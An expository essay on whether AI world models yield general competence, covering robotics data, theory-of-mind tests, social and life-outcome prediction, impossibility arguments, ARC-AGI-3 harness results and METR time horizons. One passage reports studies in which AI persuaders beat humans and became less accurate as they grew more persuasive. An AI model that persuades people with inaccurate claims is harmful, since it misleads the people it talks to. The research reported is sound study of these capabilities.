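The self-driving car company Waymo adapted Genie 3 to make the Waymo World Model, which it introduced in February 2026. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, and the model generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Ordinary internet video doesn't include lidar data, so Waymo had to train the model further for its own sensors. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation.

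Waymo uses the model to simulate events that its cars seldom or never encounter, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Stored video provides information about these events that driving could not. But the simulations are hard to check because the events are so rare. Engineers can compare a simulated lane change with thousands of real ones, but they have no similar record of what Waymo's sensors would detect in a tornado. A simulation can still help them find mistakes in the driving software, even if the details of the storm are wrong.

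### How much robot data is enough?

Zhu describes passive video and recordings labelled with actions as complementary. A model can learn from video how scenes usually change, and from labelled recordings which changes a particular body can cause. A robot can use both by generating a video of the task going well and then applying an inverse model to compute the movements that would produce that result.

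The robot company 1X described a system of this kind for its humanoid NEO in January 2026. A video generator produces a short clip of NEO carrying out an instruction, and an inverse model turns the clip into movements. Nvidia's DreamZero, from February 2026, generates the video and the movements together, and is what Zhu calls a world-action model. The table compares both systems' data with V-JEPA 2's.

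| System | Stored recordings | Robot data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | Moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65% |
| 1X's model for NEO | Internet video, plus 900 hours filmed from a person's viewpoint | 70 hours for the generator, about 400 for the inverse model | Attempted household tasks that were absent from its robot data |
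| DreamZero | Internet video, through an existing generator | About 500 hours | Did more than twice as well as leading robot models on new tasks and in new places |

The developers reported all these results themselves, and the tasks differ too much for a ranking. But each system needed only tens or hundreds of hours of robot data, a tiny amount compared with its stored video. In DreamZero's tests, 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots doing a new task also improved its performance on that task by about 42 per cent, though the video came with no separate data on the movements. Another 30 minutes of recordings was enough to adapt it to a different robot.

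Other companies are training on far more interaction data. The start-up Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of physical manipulation and was adding about 10,000 hours a week. It found that performance kept improving with more data. A small amount of robot data may therefore be enough for a system to begin acting, but not to become reliable or skilful.

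Cameras do not record what a person learns by touch, such as a cup's weight, how slippery it is or how hard someone is holding it. A network can infer some of this from how fingers bend and how people lean, but two cups that look the same may need different grips. A robot can feel the difference as soon as it lifts them, while no amount of video of the outside of the cups would reveal it beforehand.

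### LeCun and the case for scaling

LeCun left Meta arguing that the industry's focus on LLMs would lead to a dead end. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris and is its executive chairman. The company announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. It intends to build models that learn how the physical world behaves, remember past events and plan, and it says it does not expect to sell a product for about five years. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

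Other researchers expect general models to learn physics as developers give them more video, images and computing power. When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it called scaling video models a promising path towards simulators of the physical world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman that he had once thought a system would need to act in the world to understand intuitive physics, but he was surprised by how much Google's video model Veo 3 had learned from video. He thinks general intelligence may still require breakthroughs beyond scaling.

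LeCun agrees that a machine can learn most of its physical knowledge by observation, and V-JEPA 2 is his best evidence. He disagrees about what the machine should predict. Meta's researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, after training both on the same kind of robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never moved the cup to its place, whereas V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. But Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many possible movements. DreamZero, which also generates video, can choose its movements several times a second, so Cosmos's failure did not reflect a general limit of video generators.

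## How much of social life can be learned, and how much is unpredictable?

Models trained on stored data have become good at working out what people in a described situation believe and how people behave on average, but they are much worse at predicting what one particular person will do. Similarly, a person crossing a crowded room can judge what the guests know and how people usually react, but not exactly what each guest will do next.

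### Working out what other people believe

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs, wishes and feelings "theory of mind", and often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories that should have changed the answers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam couldn't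 read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski made his test stricter before publishing it in 2024. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, each with control versions in which the character knows the truth. A model earned credit for a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

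In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one small step at a time to find out why models failed it. They concluded that models often missed the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. The failures therefore came at least partly from a gap in the models' knowledge of seeing, and not only from how they handled beliefs.

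Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for each of Ullman's changes, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-5, Claude and two other models that reason in writing before they answer passed most of the tests, including the one with the transparent bag. Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself, and Claude answered that Jake believed it contained shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

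But every model failed when somebody moved an object to another visible spot while its owner was out. In one story Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene. The models may also be following a familiar plot. The test had only two stories for each change, so it shows a weakness but not how common it is.

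GPT-5 can also avoid a mistake that people make, called the curse of knowledge. Adults who know where an object has gone tend to overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100 per cent to the place where the character believed the object was, whatever it had been told about the object's true location. The study did not test whether GPT-5 would predict this mistake in adults.

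### Using beliefs to act

Answering questions about a story is easier than using the same knowledge to achieve a goal. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to shape characters' beliefs through actions instead of conversation. A model might have to make a character, Liam, believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it had to control what each character saw and when. Some goals were nested, such as giving one character a false belief about what another believes.

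GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Its success depended more than theirs on the story's setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, even though the setting made no difference to the logic, which is a modest failure of coherence. The characters also did nothing unless the model moved them, so they were far easier to manage than real people, who act on their own.

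*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models in a game against an opponent that adapted to them. They played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer program played the employer and chose whether to inspect. The program tracked the employee's habits and anticipated how the employee would respond to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less, but GPT-4.1 caught up when prompted to predict the employer's choice first.

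In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to how far ahead each opponent was thinking and did better than people. The conditions favoured the models, because people had three or four seconds for each choice, while the models received a written history of the game.

So current models can act on what other people believe in small, clearly described situations. Some of this ability may come from reinforcement learning rather than stored data. De Haan and colleagues think this training mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but they did not have the original pretrained models for comparison.

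### Why averages are easier than individuals

Some of the best results concern groups. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 participants in the United States. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message and another doesn't, and researchers compare the groups' average answers to a question. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as people of different ages, sexes, political views and so on, then compared its average answers in the same way. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

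The correlation was 0.90 for studies that hadn't been published by the end of GPT-4's training, so the results can't have been in its training data. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects, and the correlation was only about 0.37 for nine very large experiments that each compared many treatments for the same problem. Predicting which of 20 similar messages will get the most people vaccinated is harder than predicting whether a message will have any effect.

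In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to try to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The researchers then gave the LLM each transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. It matched the person's answers 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the LLM matched their answers about 85 per cent as often as they did themselves.

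Simulations that received only facts such as age, sex, race and political views reached 71 per cent on the same measure, so two hours of conversation added 14 points. The interview-based simulations scored only 66 per cent in games about sharing or investing money. The simulations again did best on group results. When the researchers ran five experiments on the participants and on their simulations, the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98.

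In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", LLM simulations of individual people built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins' answers were fairly close to those of their human counterparts, scoring about 75 per cent on a measure of closeness, but twins built only from demographic details scored just as well. The detailed information did improve the correlation between people's answers and their twins', but it still averaged only about 0.2, so the twins captured little of what made one person answer differently from another.

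A simulation can be close to everyone's answers and still miss these differences. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that predicts 4 for everybody is off by only one point for each person and gets the group's average exactly right, but its predictions contain no information about who answered 3 and who answered 5.

Averaging also removes a lot of noise. If person i's answer is

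yᵢ = μ + uᵢ

where μ is the average in the population and uᵢ is that person's difference from it, then a model needs only μ to predict a large group. When the differences have a typical size of one point, the average of 1,000 people chosen at random differs from μ by about 1/√1000, or 0.03 points. A model that knows only μ will still be about one point out on each individual. Experiments make things easier still, because random assignment puts similar mixtures of people in both groups, and their differences largely cancel out when researchers compare them.

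Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the simulated people share. If a model defaults to Western views, its answers for a thousand simulated Ethiopians may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model of human behaviour, by training Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion parameters, on the records of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. These records covered more than 60,000 people and ten million choices in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning by trial and error. They trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far.

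Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the original Llama did. It also beat psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets, and on some new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

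Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that a network can make good predictions without working like a person. They found that Centaur could repeat back a list of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. This objection matters a lot for a theory of the mind but less for a working model, which can predict people by other means. A working model would still have to predict forgetting, though.

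Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions given to Centaur for some tasks with an order always to choose the letter J. Anyone who understood this would choose J every time, but Centaur's predictions still resembled the choices of people who had received the original instructions. It was apparently predicting much of people's behaviour from patterns in their earlier choices. Under the four tests, this is a failure to respond to an intervention, because people act differently when their instructions change.

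### Forecasting events and changing minds

Entrants in forecasting tournaments predict elections, prices, wars and court rulings, which depend on the choices of many people. Cheating is difficult because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

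In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. The best LLM, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. At the rate models had been improving, the institute expected them to catch up around the end of 2026. In a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. A later version came fourth in the next tournament, according to press reports in early 2026.

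These systems search the news before they answer, so their results show what a model can do with current information as well as its training. The results also show how close models are to the best human forecasters, but not how close either is to the limit of what anybody could predict. A superforecaster who gives a coup a 10 per cent probability may be as accurate as possible, because even the officers involved do not yet know whether it will happen.

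A persuader has to change what people do as well as predict it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that models can influence people, which requires some knowledge of what persuades them.

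The systems didn't necessarily have accurate models of the individuals they talked to, since a system can apparently persuade very well by knowing what works on most people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues had tested 19 LLMs on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and figures, though the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

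### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) tested how well anyone could predict individual lives from very detailed records. The records came from a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents when the child was born and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had tested the children and visited their homes.

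They gave teams of researchers this information for 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables. They had also just collected data on the children at 15, which almost nobody had seen. The teams had to predict six outcomes at that age: the child's school grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer was laid off, and whether the carer took part in job training. The teams received the answers for half of the families and could use any method. The organisers kept most of the remaining answers for the final evaluation, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

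The score compared each prediction ŷ with the true outcome y:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average outcome among the families whose answers the teams had received. Predicting that average for everyone scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared errors shrank by a fifth, and so the typical error by only about 11 per cent. At 0.05, the typical error shrank by less than 3 per cent.

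Complicated methods added little accuracy. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than a simple regression that the organisers fitted for comparison. The regression used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so when one team predicted a family's outcome badly, the others usually did too.

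The result has limits. About 2,100 families is a small number from which to learn the effects of thousands of variables, and many answers were missing. Even a forecaster who knew every family's exact risk could also score low on rare events. If each family's risk of eviction were between 3 and 10 per cent, the best possible forecasts would all fall within that narrow range, so R² would be near zero.

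To find out why prediction had failed, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length. They divided the expected squared error for people with the same recorded features x into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − f̂(x))²

The variance on the right is the irreducible error, the differences among people whose records look identical. The other part is the learning error, which comes from the gap between the prediction f̂(x) and the true average for such people. The two parts resemble a text's entropy and a model's divergence, respectively. Data on more families or a better method can reduce the learning error, but only new information about each family can reduce the irreducible error.

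The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the child was nine, so no survey at nine could have recorded them. Others had already happened, but researchers either hadn't asked about them or had asked in a way that lost the important detail. For example, a form may record that a father has regular contact with his child, but not whether his visits help. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex methods and large datasets.

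Richer records could reduce part of this error. A family's messages might show how the father's visits go, though collecting them would raise the privacy problems discussed earlier. Even those messages could not be used to foresee a car accident five years later.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

People, unlike planets, can read forecasts about themselves and respond to them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. A forecast of heavy traffic can keep enough drivers off the road to prevent the congestion.

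Suppose 80 people would go to a café at noon if nobody published a forecast. An app begins to publish one, and every two customers it predicts put one person off. If the app predicts x customers, the number who come is

y = 80 − x/2

The app predicts 80 people from the café's records, and 40 come. If it learns from this and predicts 40 the next day, 60 come. When it then predicts 60, 50 come. The error halves each time, and the forecasts settle at about 53, which is correct because about 53 people come when the app predicts 53.

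People might react more strongly, so that every two predicted customers put off three people:

y = 80 − 3x/2

A correct forecast still exists, since a prediction of 32 would bring 32 people. But if the app starts at 40 and keeps predicting the previous day's number, 20 people will come, then 50, then 5. Each forecast is further from the truth than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if outcomes react weakly enough to the forecast, but may not otherwise.

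The app mistakenly used a record of what people did to predict what they would do in response to its own action. In Pearl's terms, it needed P(y | do(x)), which years of attendance figures from before the app existed would not supply. A forecaster who understood the reaction could predict 32 from the start. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, provided that their behaviour changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Performativity makes social prediction harder, but not impossible in principle. For a system that advises millions of people, however, records of how they behaved before it gave advice will be less useful.

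### An argument that general AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that difficulties of this kind rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI) altogether. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They say that no machine will ever match the general abilities even of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

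- **A1.** AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
- **B1.** Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
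- **C.** AGI is therefore impossible.

They use "impossible" to mean that mathematics rules it out, as it rules out a program that can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. Faster computers or more data would not help.

Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts as it develops, and its parts interact in different ways depending on what they are. Several physical forces act in it at once. Its average past behaviour is a poor guide to its future, and a supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow large. Weather and stock markets are common examples, and Landgrebe and Smith place brains, conversations and societies in the same class.

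Landgrebe and Smith had already applied the idea to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which gave three reasons why no machine could learn to hold a convincing open-ended conversation. First, they argued that dialogue doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model, because what someone says may depend on something from long before and not just on the last few remarks. Second, they argued that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data. Third, they argued that much of what people mean is left unsaid, so a machine couldn't learn it from the words alone.

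Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in the second edition of their book.

### Human competence without perfect models

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse not knowing how to model complex systems fully with never being able to. They give evidence that nobody currently knows how, but to argue that nobody ever could, they mostly cite the difficulty of the mathematics and the opinions of great physicists. Unlike the result about whether programs stop, their claim has no proof. Rapaport adds that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

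He also asks why AGI would need a perfect model. Every model has to leave things out, because a mind that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People get by with partial knowledge and often make mistakes, such as misjudging emergencies and missing puns, two failures that Landgrebe and Smith count against machines. Human drivers crash, so a self-driving car with fewer serious crashes would be an improvement even though nobody could prove it safe.

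Simon makes a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith's claim that people cope with complex systems. It isn't clear that coping with a hurricane or a stock market crash, as people do, requires accurate prediction. If coping means getting by with rough approximations, computers can use those too, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best tools people have. If it means more than that, people can't do it either. In both cases, human intelligence is no reason to demand a perfect model from a machine.

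The objection fits what the forecasting and Fragile Families results show about people. Superforecasters are often wrong, and when their child was nine, few parents could have said whether they would be laid off within six years. The woman with the coffee crosses the room by leaving some space, watching, and stopping when she has to.

Simon also distinguishes copying one individual from producing another member of the same kind. Nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes usually do. Likewise, an AGI would not have to copy any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may work against people who hope to live on as exact digital copies of themselves, although Simon thinks even that is unsettled.

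Predicting exactly what a friend will write in her next message is nearly impossible, but writing a message she might have sent is much easier. An LLM that has learned the right probabilities will fail at the first task but can still do the second.

### Which premise does the evidence bear on?

The Fragile Families results support a weak form of the claim that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system. Even large teams with detailed records could predict very little about individual lives years ahead, though this doesn't show that a better model is mathematically impossible. Results on averages are evidence against the claim, because an aggregate of complex systems can be much easier to predict than any one of them. GPT-4, for example, predicted how groups would respond to many experiments without any accurate model of the people in them.

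Current AI bears most directly on A2, the premise that engineers would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Engineers built GPT-5 by applying a training procedure to a great deal of data, not by modelling a brain, and the resulting network can work out that Sam expects popcorn in a transparent bag. An anonymous reader's review of the book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), points out that people often build things they don't understand. This doesn't refute the premise, because a defender can say that GPT-5 is not an AGI, and it is a separate question whether such abilities add up to reliable work over long tasks. But a proof of impossibility needs premises that are close to self-evident, and this one now looks doubtful.

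The claims about conversation are the easiest to check. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith had said that passing Turing's test would not prove general intelligence, and five minutes of small talk leaves out much of what people do in conversation. But they had also said that no amount of data could train a machine to converse convincingly, and that it would fail because of what people leave unsaid. Both claims are hard to reconcile with chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now talk to about almost any subject.

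Landgrebe and Smith maintain in the second edition that their arguments already apply to LLMs such as ChatGPT. Their most useful point about LLMs is that societies keep changing, so even a correct model of a society goes out of date. People face the same problem and deal with it by continuing to watch and listen. Someone who comes home after 20 years abroad has an outdated model of how to behave at a party, but usually corrects most of it within a few weeks.

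## Does a good model of the world amount to general competence?

Competence takes goals, planning, error correction and memory as well as a model of the world. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a crowded room may know exactly how cups and crowds behave, but they still have to decide where to take the coffee, choose a route, notice when it starts to slosh, and remember who asked for it. In unfamiliar surroundings, competence also takes learning during the task.

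For Zhu, a world model gives the probability of each result of an action, while a policy gives the probability of choosing each action, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where g is the goal and hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Zhu points out that an agent may need this history even if it can see the whole state of its surroundings, because past results help it work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

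The theorems that capable agents must contain a world model do not imply that a system with a good world model must be capable, so such a system could still act badly.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each depending on the ones before, and an agent gets each step right with probability p. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every step right is

P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ

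An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, it will complete the 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Alaswad and colleagues use this calculation to argue that LLMs are badly suited to long tasks. Because an LLM predicts from its own output, an early mistake can make its later predictions wrong too. They think a system that keeps an explicit record of the state of the world is better able to correct itself, because it can compare its predictions with what it observes.

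But the formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before going on, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is again about 90 per cent. An LLM can make such repairs if it gets feedback from its surroundings, such as an error message.

Not every error ruins a task, either. In the text adventure that Li, Wang and colleagues studied, their network predicted the game's response word for word in only 71 per cent of cases. If every mismatch had caused failure, only about 3 per cent of ten-step games could have succeeded. Yet in the replays described earlier, actions chosen inside the network succeeded 92 per cent as often as those chosen in direct play. Many of the mismatches must have been differences in wording or in details that did not affect the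 next move.

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as spilling coffee or sending an email to the wrong person. Others are hard to notice because they come from a wrong theory of how something works. An agent with such a theory will keep making the same mistake, and may interpret each new result to fit the theory.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, tests whether a system can form a correct theory and act on it in an environment it has never seen. The games show coloured cells on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The player receives no instructions and has to work out both how to play and what counts as winning.

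The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two finished.

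The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the median number among people who completed the level, with a cap to limit the effect of unusually fast solutions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. This makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. A score of 100 per cent is also well above average human performance, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

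When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two slightly later models. The most common failure was to learn what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never learned that copying a pattern required rotating the container and then dipping it.

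In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, which made the theory look right. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Knowledge from stored data sometimes made the models play worse. Both mistook the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who thought aloud while playing, found that people also use analogies with familiar things and guess some of the rules before seeing them at work. Such analogies can save a lot of exploration, as long as the player drops them when they fail.

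### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Scores rose very quickly over the next six months. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and determines what it remembers from one action to the next. The table separates minimal harnesses from those that use a developer's own memory features. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the semi-private games but uses them to test commercial models.

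| Model | Games | Minimal harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI ran the same model with its reasoning kept and older material summarised instead of deleted, the score almost tripled and the model produced only a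 sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, published in September 2026, varied with how much of the model's earlier work the test harness retained. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. Its best Standard result, 62.7 per cent, came from a higher setting. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

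These comparisons are unusually direct evidence that competence requires more than a model of the world. The network's parameters, and so everything it had learned from stored data, were the same in both harnesses. The harnesses differed in how well they let it retain what it learned during the game.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the finished product. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general memory settings that any customer can use but objects to software designed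 for the test.

Software of that kind has produced some high scores on the public games. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against everything it had seen, simplify it, and use it to plan. The system scored 58 per cent and finished 15 of the 25 games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) combined a similar method with a memory system and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the software's designers can study them. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent in a variant of one public game and left it at 0 in another.

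Astra did much of this without such help. It invented a shorthand in its notes for objects, positions, rules and planned moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added models of fighting and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The people in the original tests had no such tools.

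In these games, Astra passes a demanding version of the tests of intervention and use in action. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Nothing happens while the player thinks, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the player doesn't have to understand or persuade anyone else.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

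METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to models. They fit a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time.

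METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, METR would need more tasks that take people days or weeks, which are expensive to create and to time.

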